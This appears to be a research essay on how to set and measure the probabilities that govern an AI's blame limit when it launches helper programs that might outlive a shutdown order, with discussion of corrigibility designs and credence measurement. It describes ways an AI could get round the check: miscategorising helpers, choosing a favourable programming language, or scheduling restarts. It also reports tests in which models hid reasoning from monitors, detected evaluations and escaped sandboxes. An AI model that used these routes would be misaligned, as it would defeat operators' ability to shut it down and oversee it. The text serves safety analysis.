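### How much to fix

The designer might fix only the prior. The AI then starts from Beta(20, 80) but decides what counts as evidence. In the helper example, it might decide that 400 clean runs of a similar program are as informative as launches and add them to the log. The survival probability would fall from 0.164 to 23/540, or about 0.043, and the blame difference would be 0.033, within the limit of 0.05. Those runs might be excellent evidence, but an AI that wants to skip the relay has a reason to count them even if they aren't.

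If the designer also fixes the updating rule, the AI loses that choice. The designer specifies which records to use, which program counts the survivors, and how to combine the counts with the prior. Here, "designer-fixed standard" refers to this version, which gave the figure of 0.164.

The designer could go further and fix the final probability, telling the AI to treat every helper without a relay as having a 0.2 chance of surviving, whatever the log shows. Every such launch would then have a blame difference of 0.19. For a single launch, this amounts to the rule "always attach a relay", the kind Holmes expected courts to develop. Unlike that rule, the probabilities also let the AI compare combined risks. If thirty helpers with relays each have an independent 0.01 chance of surviving, there is a 0.26 chance that at least one does, so launching all thirty is riskier than launching one helper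 without a relay.

### The case for fixing them

People can inspect fixed beliefs before the AI is deployed. Suppose a log of 40 launches contained no survivors. With a Beta(20, 80) prior, the survival probability would still be 20/140, or about 0.143, and the limit would forbid a launch without a relay. The designer therefore knows in advance that no log of 40 launches can permit one. A reviewer who thinks this is too strict can dispute the 20 and the 80. To dispute the AI's credence of 0.02, the reviewer would first have to find out where it came from.

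Fixed beliefs also protect against the AI's later errors. If the AI misreads its log and records no survivors, the figure calculated from the uniform prior drops from 0.095 to 0.024, which is low enough to permit the launch. The designer's figure drops only from 0.164 to 0.143. If a separate program does the counting, the AI's miscount doesn't affect the designer's figure. Further training that makes the AI more optimistic doesn't affect it either, and neither does the AI reading on a web page that helpers always stop.

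Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also want a standard that an AI's overconfidence can't lower. They study systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. To decide who is responsible for a particular mistake, they replace the real probabilities with ones adjusted to reflect the epistemic level an AI ought to have.

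One of the systems Qi and colleagues tested looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weak image classifier serves as the AI, and a stronger one stands in for the doctor. The AI flags an image for the doctor if its probability of pneumonia falls between two thresholds. The system made 158 errors. The doctor alone would have avoided 73 of them (the "avoidable" errors) and made the other 85 too (the "inevitable" errors). The AI flagged only 2 of the 85 inevitable errors.

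Flagging those 83 images would have changed nothing, so on the facts the AI's blame difference for each is 0. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the flagging mechanism's designer responsible, because they adjust the measure to assume that an AI should always consider that asking a person might help. This raises the number of errors for which the two share responsibility from 73 to 156.

That verdict seems right, but an ordinary estimate would also support it. The AI must decide whether to flag an image before it is clear whether the doctor would make the same mistake. The doctor would have prevented 73 of the 156 unflagged errors, or 47%, so asking had a fair chance of helping. The adjusted measure matters more when the AI is overconfident. If it gives a wrong diagnosis a credence of 0.999, its own estimate leaves almost no room for a doctor to improve the result, and the fixed assumption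 stops that estimate from excusing its failure to ask. Qi and colleagues state their measure's assumption but give no numbers for it, so a designer who adopted their approach would still have to choose something like 20 and 80.

### When there is no good number

Sometimes a designer has no good basis for choosing a probability. In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) think a model of responsibility should then leave it out. Their main concern is climate change, where scientists can attach probabilities to some effects but can only list the possibilities for others. Their decision trees therefore contain probability nodes, which have a number on each branch, and ambiguity nodes, which have no numbers. Whoever draws the tree must decide which kind to use. One approach they describe is to ask whether the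 agent could reasonably believe in particular probabilities.

Heitzig and Hiller describe an example they call "load and shoot", in which an agent can fire at an innocent prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. If we treat the two possibilities as equally likely, the blame difference for firing is 0.5. But Heitzig and Hiller argue that the shooter is fully responsible even if the gun turns out to be empty, because she couldn't know that and had to take into account that it might be loaded.

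They also don't accept beliefs about what other people will do as a justification, because they treat every agent as having free will. Someone who throws a stone at a window can't plead that another person had probably broken it already.

This matters for the helper example, which assumes that a shutdown order is certain. If the AI could instead estimate that operators order a shutdown after only one launch in fifty, it could multiply the blame difference of 0.154 by 0.02 and get 0.003, well within the limit. But on Heitzig and Hiller's view, the order is somebody else's choice, so the AI can't use the order's probability to reduce the blame difference, which stays at 0.154.

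The view has harsh consequences in other cases. In an election with two options, two of Heitzig and Hiller's four measures assign full responsibility to each voter who chose the bad option, because that vote might have been decisive. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each winning voter in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of only 1/6. Heitzig and Hiller aim to assign responsibility generously, and they concede that none of their measures clearly outperforms the others.

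### Planning on a false belief

Some designs for AI that accepts shutdown rely much more heavily on fixed beliefs, because the AI plans as if something false were true. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that learns about the real world as accurately as it can, then plans in a deliberately inaccurate model of it, the planning world. Pressing the stop button doesn't stop the agent in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent a press. It chooses the action that is best in the planning world and performs it in the real world, where the button does work.

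Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would eventually remove a button that stands in the way of its goals, and replies that the goals belong to the agent in the planning world, where the button doesn't stand in the way. The agent can still have indirect reasons to interfere with the button. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might plan to coerce people into helping. Using its model of those people, it might predict that threats work better if it first blocks their access to the button.

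The helper example suggests another problem. In the planning world, the agent carries on after someone presses the button, but a helper with a relay may still receive the order and stop. The relay would then not benefit the agent and could cause it to lose a helper, so the agent would prefer to launch the helper without a relay.

A different design, which gives the AI two internal planners, each with a veto, handles helpers better. One planner is meant to complete the task and plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed. The other is meant to ensure a proper shutdown and plans as if a press is certain, so it would normally veto a helper that ignores shutdown orders. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, review a related method called causal indifference, which evaluates plans as if someone had set the shutdown instruction from outside. They find that it encourages an AI to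 prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating helpers that resist it, but doesn't encourage the AI to keep the human properly informed.

A common objection is that agents like these take bad bets. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the button stays unpressed. A planner certain that the button will stay unpressed would pay almost a dollar for the ticket. If operators press the button in three runs out of ten, the ticket is worth 70 cents, and anyone who knows this can profit at the AI's expense. The same error can spoil ordinary plans, because the AI treats whether the button gets pressed as unrelated to whether someone is reaching for it. Defenders of the two-planner design reply that some inefficiency may be acceptable in exchange for an AI that accepts shutdown.

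Hudson gets a similar effect without a false belief. The AI can refuse shutdown without penalty. It predicts how much reward each action would bring if it refused. If it accepts, it still receives that amount, plus a small bonus. It has no reason to refuse, but it can accurately predict what would happen if it did.

Using fixed beliefs only to compute blame is a smaller step than planning with them. The AI in the helper example still uses its own credence of 0.02 to make plans and answer questions. It would pay up to 2 cents for a contract that paid a dollar if a helper without a relay survived. An AI that planned with the designer's figure of 0.164 would pay up to 16 cents. The AI in the example uses the designer's figure only to check options against the limit. A wrong figure can forbid an option the AI should have taken or permit one it shouldn't have, but it doesn't distort the AI's other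 decisions.

However, an AI with accurate beliefs may know where the designer's figures are wrong. Suppose the designer has given helpers written in a certain programming language a survival probability of 0.02, while the AI's own credence is 0.3. The check would permit the AI to launch one of these helpers without a relay, so an AI that wants to save time could choose to write its helpers in that language.

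### Slow learning

A prior that is hard to move by mistake is also hard to move with good evidence. The limit permits a launch without a relay once the survival probability is no higher than 0.06. If the designer starts from Beta(20, 80) with no log and every new launch is clean, this takes n launches, where

20/(100 + n) ≤ 0.06

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 234. With the uniform prior, the condition is 1/(2 + n) ≤ 0.06, so 15 clean launches are enough. Under either prior, each survivor raises the required number of launches by about 17.

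Most logs will contain some survivors. The table shows roughly how many launches each prior needs if helpers survive at a steady rate.

| Share of helpers that survive | Launches needed, Beta(20, 80) | Launches needed, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 234 | 15 |
| 2% | 350 | 22 |
| 4% | 700 | 44 |
| 5% | 1,400 | 88 |

As with a forecaster, the limit itself can keep the designer from getting this evidence. The designer can still collect it through tests that launch harmless helpers on a spare machine and order each one to stop. Running a few hundred tests is practical if each takes a few seconds, but not if each takes a week.

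In the helper example, slow learning means only that the AI keeps attaching relays it may not need. Slow learning does more damage if the designer's initial beliefs are too optimistic. Suppose the designer had chosen Beta(2, 198), which puts the survival rate at 0.01 and gives that figure the weight of 200 launches. If no earlier launches had been logged, eleven helpers in a row could survive before the limit ruled out another launch without a relay.

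Even an AI that starts with a cautious prior reacts slowly to bad results after a long run of good ones. After 1,000 clean launches, a Beta(20, 80) prior becomes Beta(20, 1080). If a system update then caused half of all helpers to survive, the AI would launch about 105 more without relays before the limit forbade the practice, and about 52 of those would survive. The designer could shorten the delay without changing the prior by changing the updating rule to count only the most recent 300 launches.

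### Pessimism that cancels out

The blame difference is one risk minus another, so a pessimistic prior makes the AI more careful only if it raises the first risk more than the second. In the helper example, the designer was pessimistic about launches without relays but left the risk with a relay at 0.01. Suppose the designer is also pessimistic about launches with relays and gives their risk a prior of Beta(15, 85). The log covers only launches without relays, so the estimated risk with a relay stays at 0.15. The blame difference for skipping the relay then falls from 0.154 to 0.014, which is within the limit, so the AI may skip it.

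Using the same prior for both options makes matters worse. If the designer starts both at Beta(20, 80), updating on the log lowers the estimated risk without a relay to 0.164 and leaves the estimate with one at 0.20. Skipping the relay then has a blame difference of 0 and attaching it has a blame difference of 0.036, so an AI with a limit of 0.03 would have to leave the relay off.

One remedy is to be pessimistic about the action under assessment and optimistic about the alternative. But every option is an alternative to the others, so each would need two probabilities. Another remedy is to set a second limit on the survival probability. A ceiling of 0.10 would forbid launching without a relay, where the probability is 0.164, and also launching with one, where it is 0.15. The AI would then have to stop and ask the operator, which is sensible if the designer really believes that relays fail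 so often.

Heitzig and Hiller's work on ambiguity suggests a third remedy. Suppose the designer lists four kinds of machine the AI might be running on, without assigning them probabilities. For each kind of machine, an option's gap is how much worse it is than the better option on that machine.

| Kind of machine | Survival without relay | Survival with relay | Gap without relay | Gap with relay |
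|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every stop signal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys only signals sent through a relay | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Ignores every stop signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a fault that makes relays keep helpers alive | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.29 |

One of Heitzig and Hiller's measures bases blame on how much an action raises the probability of the bad outcome in the worst case. Here the worst case is a machine that ignores every signal. The helper survives on that machine with or without a relay, so neither launch gets any blame. Heitzig and Hiller criticise this measure for letting agents ignore the possibility that acting differently would help.

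A second measure compares the options on each machine and takes the largest gap. Launching without a relay scores 0.89, and pessimism about machines that ignore every signal can't lower that score. But launching with a relay scores 0.29, so every option exceeds the limit. Heitzig and Hiller call such assessments "tragic" and fix them by subtracting the lowest available score from each option's score. Launching without a relay then scores 0.60 and launching with one scores 0, so the AI has an option within the limit.

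### Risks the designer left out

The table of machines works only if the designer has listed the kind that matters. Priors have the same weakness, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis, so one that starts at zero stays at zero.

Evidence can raise a small probability, but not a probability of zero. Suppose the designer thinks that helpers on a new machine survive 5% of the time, but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine never stops them. If the first three helpers survive, the probability that the machine never stops them rises to about 0.89. If the designer had given that possibility zero probability, the AI would still use a survival rate of 5% after a hundred survivors.

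Carey and Everitt point to this kind of failure in AI assistants that try to infer what a person values. Such an assistant can treat a shutdown order as evidence that the person would be better off if it stopped. They note that it may ignore the order if its prior is inaccurate. For example, if the prior rules out the values the person holds, no instruction can teach the assistant what they are. A designer's mistake can then defeat the purpose of shutdown orders, which is to let people correct the AI.

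The designer's categories can also leave out a risk that the AI can see. Suppose a helper stops when ordered but is scheduled to restart the next morning. The designer provided for only two results, surviving and stopping, so the log would record even forty such helpers as stopped. The AI may have written the restart schedule itself and be nearly certain that the helper will come back, but the designer's calculation can't include that knowledge.

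Somebody also has to assign each new launch to a category. If the AI does, it could call the helper a "scheduled task" and apply a different prior, so fixing the numbers doesn't fully protect the calculation from the AI's judgment. The designer could have a separate program classify launches and tell the AI to consult the operator when a launch fits no category or when the results become very unlikely under every hypothesis on the list. Neither measure would catch the helper that restarts in the morning, because it fits a category and its results look normal.

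### A programmer's knowledge in court

The closest legal parallel is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about cryptocurrency trades that no human decided to make. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that needed a price even when nobody else was placing orders. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

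In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs, which had been placing most of the orders that kept the market active. Few orders were left, and the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. So few sell orders remained that the best price was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

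Quoine argued that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the trades rested on a mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had known the trades were happening. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They decided that he had not. His main aim had been to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and to know about the mistake he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of failures. The majority therefore rejected Quoine's argument that the contracts were invalid.

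Boonen's beliefs played the same role as the designer's prior in the helper example, and they didn't include the chain of events that mattered. Judge Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it was wrong to leave out the actual circumstances. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew about them would have thought. Boonen in effect answered that question himself when he saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test works for a court, which can reverse a trade afterwards. A program could apply it in advance only if it could recognise that the market had broken down.

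The majority counted what Boonen knew when he wrote the program and anything that he or whoever was running it learned before the trades took place, because a person who discovers a flaw and leaves the program running may be taking advantage of it. By the same reasoning, a designer who learns that helpers survive more often than the prior implies can't keep relying on what seemed true when they chose that prior. The parallel is limited, because the case concerned knowledge of someone else's mistake, not how much care to take over a risk.

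The majority largely followed the approach of the trial judge, who had limited it to deterministic programs. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An AI that reads a log and arrives at a credence of 0.02 fits that description better than B2C2's program did. But a court could consider that credence only if someone could find out what it was.

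## Can an AI's actual credences be measured?

An AI can print "2%" without having a degree of belief of 0.02, just as a spreadsheet can. A model's credence that a helper will survive can be measured only if something inside the model works as a credence, and the measurement has to separate it from everything else that affects what the model writes and does.

### What would count as a credence

*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) defines belief in a claim, roughly, as a tendency to reason and act in ways that would make sense if the claim were true. On this view an AI can have beliefs without having a brain, and its beliefs can come in degrees. A bank's algorithm has a belief in this sense when it rates an applicant as likely to default and refuses the loan. Ma and Valton think people who find "belief" too strong could say "belief-like state" with little loss.

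Some sceptics reply that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this confuses what training selects for with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people keep track of many truths because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might similarly keep track of truths because that helps it predict text.

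Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a pattern inside a model is a belief. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | In the helper example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right about settled facts the model should know | The model marks "a process can outlive its parent" as true |
| Coherence | Readings obey the rules of probability and don't change with the wording | A credence of 0.02 in survival goes with 0.98 in stopping |
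| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A method that works on capital cities also works on helpers |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern when it produces its output | Strengthening the pattern for "this helper will survive" makes the AI attach relays more often |

They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. Accuracy is easy to check on questions such as the capital of France. The accuracy standard applies only to settled facts, though, so a model can meet it and still be badly wrong about helpers.

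Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, add that a model could have beliefs without having credences. It might mark claims only as true or false, with no degrees in between. Such a model would mark "this helper will stop" as true whether the log supported a survival probability of 0.02 or 0.095, so there would be no credence to compare with a blame limit. Keeling and Street concluded that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive.

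The own-credence standard also requires the model's credence at the moment of launch. A model can take in new information during a session without any change to its weights, so its credence might be 0.10 before it reads the log and 0.02 afterwards.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is for the developer to ask the model how likely the helper is to still be running after a shutdown order, and to record the answer, such as 2%, as the model's credence. An AI that writes out its own blame calculation gets its probability in much the same way, so any fault in this method also affects the AI's use of the standard.

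Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question might get "2%" once and "5%" the next. Developers can ask a hundred times and take the typical answer. Keeling and Street allow that this could work under the right settings, but point out that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. A model could answer "2%" every time because that figure is common in software manuals.

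Checking an AI's answers for calibration doesn't show whether they reflect its actual credences, because a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. If an AI's credences are badly calibrated, its honest reports will be too, and the own-credence standard requires those reports even when better forecasts are available.

With people, experimenters can pay for honesty. Under a payment rule based on the Brier score, someone who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's actual credence is q, the expected payment is

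1 − q(1 − q) − (x − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when x = q, so an honest report earns the most in expectation. But the incentive is tiny for rare events. Someone with a credence of 0.02 who reports 0 loses an expected 0.04 cents. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that payment works on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Developers could reward accurate reports during training instead, but that might change the reports without changing whatever drives the model's choices.

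Developers have been able to check a model's reports against the reasoning it writes while it works. If an AI reports 2% but its reasoning includes "this helper will probably hang", something is wrong with the report. This check is becoming weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests the institute ran on models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found in its own tests that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

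AISI's result shows that a worry can be missing from a model's written reasoning and still affect what the model does. The models had been told to leave something out, so the result doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

### Reading the probabilities of answer words

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, then drawing one. Developers who can see these probabilities can ask "Will this helper survive a shutdown order?" and look up the probability of "Yes" instead of sampling a hundred answers.

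The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature, T, which the user chooses:

probability of a word = e^(score/T) / sum of e^(score/T) over all words

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 at T = 1, or odds of 1 to 49. Raising T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 1 to 7, or a probability of 0.125. If the developer reads these probabilities as credences, the blame difference for skipping the relay rises from 0.01 to 0.115 and the verdict changes, even though nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

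A question usually has more than two possible answers. Suppose that at T = 1 the model assigns a probability of 0.012 to "Yes", 0.006 to other words that mean yes, 0.582 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.30 to "Unlikely", 0.06 to "Perhaps" and 0.04 to words that make no sense as an answer. Keeling and Street discuss three rules for turning such figures into a credence, the first three in the table. The last rule counts "Unlikely" as a probability of 0.1 and "Perhaps" as 0.4.

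| Rule | Calculation | Credence | Blame difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only "Yes" | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Count every word for yes | 0.012 + 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Divide by all the yes and no answers | 0.018/0.600 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Include the hedged answers | (0.018 + 0.030 + 0.024)/0.96 | 0.075 | 0.065 |

The launch without a relay is within the limit of 0.05 on every rule except the last. Keeling and Street reject the first three rules. Counting only "Yes" ignores other ways of saying yes, and adding those still leaves some probability on nonsense words. Dividing by the total probability of the yes and no answers discards "Unlikely" and "Perhaps", which express real opinions. But Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a hedging word with the probability the word expresses. The values of 0.1 and 0.4 are only guesses, and rewording the question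 can change all the figures.

A deeper problem is that these are probabilities of words. A person who thinks a helper has a 2% chance of surviving will almost always answer "No", and so will a person who thinks the chance is 20%. If a model has learned to predict what such people write, the probability it gives to "Yes" may reflect how many of them would say yes, which could be quite different from how confident they are or how confident the model is.

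The method also used to miss most of what a model could work out, because it reads the probabilities before the model has written any reasoning. If a model needed to count survivors in writing, its first-word probabilities would be poorly informed. This limitation is shrinking as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve this way, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

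OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to better basic text prediction and partly to some changes in how developers build models. A current model could therefore have taken the whole log into account before producing its first word. That word's probability would then be based on more information, but it would be just as hard to turn into a credence.

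### Inferring credences from choices

Economists and decision theorists often infer beliefs from choices. Suppose you can have either a dollar if a helper survives or a dollar if a die lands on six. If you choose the die, you presumably think the helper has less than a one-in-six chance of surviving. An experimenter can narrow down your credence by varying the comparison. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility, where utility is how much it values each outcome. He also proved that only one set of credences fits this description.

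Choices about relays tell us much less. Suppose developers test an AI with no blame limit and vary how much time it saves by skipping the relay. Let p be its credence that a helper without a relay survives, and let m be how much it minds a survivor, in the same units as the saving. The AI attaches the relay if

(p − 0.01) × m > saving

Suppose one AI thinks survival unlikely but minds it a great deal (p = 0.02, m = 98), while a second thinks survival is as likely as not but hardly minds it (p = 0.50, m = 2). The left side is 0.98 for both, so the two AIs will make the same choice however the developers vary the saving. For example, both skip the relay if doing so saves 1 unit, and both attach it if skipping saves 0.9. Yet under the own-credence standard the blame difference is 0.01 for the first AI and 0.49 for the second, so the limit would permit only the first to skip the relay.

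Developers can tell them apart by adding a case in which they know what the AI believes. Suppose they show each AI a machine whose settings show that it responds only to stop signals sent through a relay. As before, a helper on such a machine survives with probability 0.90 without a relay and 0.01 with one.

| AI | Credence on an ordinary machine | How much it minds a survivor | Most it would give up for a relay, ordinary machine | Most it would give up for a relay, machine with known settings |
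|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.02 | 98 | 0.98 | 87.2 |
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 2 | 0.98 | 1.78 |

Dividing the last column by 0.89, the known difference in risk, gives how much each AI minds a survivor. The developers can then use that figure to calculate the AI's credence for the ordinary machine. For the worried AI, 87.2/0.89 is about 98, so its credence is 0.98/98 + 0.01, or 0.02.

This works only if the AI believes the settings and minds a surviving helper as much on the test machine as on a real one. An AI that suspects a test may think the helper would do no harm. In 96% of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

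Bets with a separate prize look like a way round the problem, because the worried AI would pay little for a ticket that wins if the helper survives and the indifferent one would pay more. But the value of the prize may depend on the event. Suppose the prize is an hour of extra computing time, and an AI values it 5.16 times as much when it still has a helper running that can use it. With a credence of 0.02 in survival, it will value a ticket on survival the same as a lottery ticket that wins with probability

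(5.16 × 0.02)/(5.16 × 0.02 + 0.98) ≈ 0.095

An AI that values computing time more in one case than in the other could bet just like an AI that has a different credence, 0.095, and values computing time equally in both. Savage's theorem derives a unique credence by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every situation. Choices between such bets can't test that assumption, because both combinations of credence and utility predict the same choices.

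How serious this problem is depends on what a credence is. Some economists treat credences as only a summary of choices, so if two descriptions fit the choices equally well, neither is more correct. The own-credence standard would then have no single figure to use. Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers mean something stronger, an internal state that helps explain what the model does. If they are right, one description is correct, but the model's choices alone are not enough to identify it.

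Herrmann and Levinstein thought in 2024 that language models offered too little behaviour to infer credences from, since they only produced text and did no long-term planning. Models now run commands and start programs, so there are many more choices to observe, but those choices are no easier to interpret.

AISI also told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did carry out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The refusals alone don't show whether the model expected to be caught or objected to breaking out. AISI left them out of the success rate, which makes sense for measuring ability, but a measure of the model's beliefs would have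 to explain them.

### Training a probe

The remaining method looks inside the model. As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then look for weights that make a weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones. A common kind of probe turns the sum, s, into a number between 0 and 1:

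probe output = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −3.89 gives 0.02. To measure the AI's credence about the helper, developers would run "This helper will survive a shutdown order" through the model and apply the probe's weights to the resulting activations, not to the text of the sentence.

Early methods handled negation poorly. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data had no sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't fix this. Another early method, by Burns and colleagues, used no labels and searched for a pattern that treated statements and their negations consistently.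 Herrmann and Levinstein report that it also failed on negations.

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model used the pattern they had found. They asked it whether a statement was true, then changed its activations so that the pattern for a true statement looked like the one for a false statement. If this makes the model's answers worse, the pattern probably helps produce them, which is much better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy alone. But they also found that the pattern for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about the same kind of thing, such as cities, which counts against uniformity.

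A probe meant to detect belief can detect several other things instead. On a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that most educated people accept and that anyone can look up. A probe might therefore detect the usual description in manuals, which is that helpers stop, even if the model has learned from the log that some of them don't. Keeling and Street add that a probe could pick up desires that happen to match the truth. In the helper example, a low reading for "this helper will survive" might mean that the AI doesn't want the helper to survive.

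The probe's output may also not be a credence. A probe trained on settled facts estimates how likely a statement is to belong with the true ones. Someone who knows a die is fair has a credence of about 0.167 that it will land on six, but the probe isn't trained to output that figure. Developers could check what it outputs by running statements with known odds through the model.

The developers could also change the evidence. With 0, 3 or 20 survivors in 40 launches, the uniform prior leads to survival probabilities of 0.024, 0.095 and 0.500, so the reading should rise with the number of survivors if the AI learns from the log in roughly this way. But a probe that only detects the number of survivors mentioned would also pass that test. To check for this, the developers could keep the number the same but tell the AI that the log comes from a very different kind of machine, which should make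 it rely on the log less. They could also tell it that a surviving helper would do no harm. If the reading rises, the probe has probably been measuring how much the AI minds survival, because the helper is no more likely to survive than before.

### Translating internal activity into text

Since those early probes, researchers have built tools that can read much more than true or false from a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modules that both start as copies of the model being studied. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely, so the description has to contain information about it.

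The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. A designer would want to detect this kind of belief, because it affects how a model behaves and would be missed by someone who only read its answers.

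But this belief has no number attached. A description might say "expects the helper to stop, probably", and somebody would then have to decide what probability "probably" stands for, as with the answer word "Unlikely". Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model. If changing the AI's credence from 0.02 to 0.095 alters the activation only slightly, a description that omits the difference scores almost as well.

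Anthropic's researchers have also improved a tool that lists the concepts a model is working with at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the new version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If it found "survive" while an AI was deciding about a relay, the developers would know that the AI was considering survival. That would be useful, because an AI that never considers the risk gets no blame under the own-credence standard. But the developers still wouldn't know how likely the AI thought survival was.

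Tools like these matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the same concern as a reason for Anthropic's team to work on inspecting activations directly.

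Lindsey wants to use these techniques to monitor models, but a blame limit requires more precision than monitoring does. A monitor looking for a hidden plan only needs to recognise that there is one, while a designer applying the own-credence standard has to tell a credence of 0.02 from one of 0.07.

### What each standard needs measured

The own-credence standard requires measuring the AI's actual credences at the moment of each launch, one for launching with a relay and another for launching without. If the credence with a relay is 0.01, the verdict on launching without one changes at a credence of 0.06. Suppose a method's readings can be off by 0.05 in either direction. A reading of 0.02 without a relay could then come from any credence up to 0.07, so the launch could be on either side of the limit. To be safe, the designer would have to require a relay whenever the reading was above 0.01,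 which would forbid many launches that the standard permits.

An AI can still apply the standard without anyone measuring its credences, by putting its own figure into the formula. The designer then has to trust that this figure also guides the AI's other decisions. An AI that enters 0.02 and then prepares for the helper to survive may be using two different credences.

Under the reasonable-agent standard, the designer has to know what evidence the AI had, which is easier to establish. The developers can save everything the AI received and record which files it opened. A separate program can then count the survivors and calculate the probability, regardless of what the AI concluded from them. But a miscount can change the result. Starting from the uniform prior, a program that misses one of the three survivors gets a blame difference of 0.061, which still rules out the launch. If it misses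 two, the difference is 0.038, and the AI may skip the relay.

Testing what the AI learned in training still means measuring a belief, but the designer only needs to find out whether the AI knows a settled fact, such as that a process can outlive its parent, and not exactly how confident it is. Asking the AI and using probes both work better for this than for measuring a small probability.

The designer-fixed standard doesn't require measuring the AI's beliefs, but somebody has to sort the evidence into the designer's categories by deciding what kind of program each helper is and whether it survived. Miscounting survivors does little harm because the designer's prior outweighs the log.

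Using the wrong category matters much more. Suppose the designer has given scheduled tasks a prior of Beta(2, 198), and someone classifies an ordinary helper as a scheduled task. With the same log, the survival probability is 5/240, or about 0.021, and the blame difference is 0.011, so the AI is permitted to skip the relay. With the correct category, it would not have been permitted to do so even if someone had overlooked every survivor in the log.

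## What happens when the AI can influence the beliefs it is judged by?

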